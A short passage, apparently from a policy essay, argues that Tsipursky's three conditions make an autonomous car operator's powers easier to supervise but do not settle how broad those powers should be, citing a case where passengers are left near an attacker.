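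Tsipursky's three conditions would make any power easier to supervise, but they do not determine how much power anyone should have. A company could define its operators' powers so narrowly that operators could never move a car while a person was nearby, log every refusal, and still leave its passengers beside an attacker. Regulators would also have to decide when the car should leave, such as when it has a clear path and the passengers face a serious threat.
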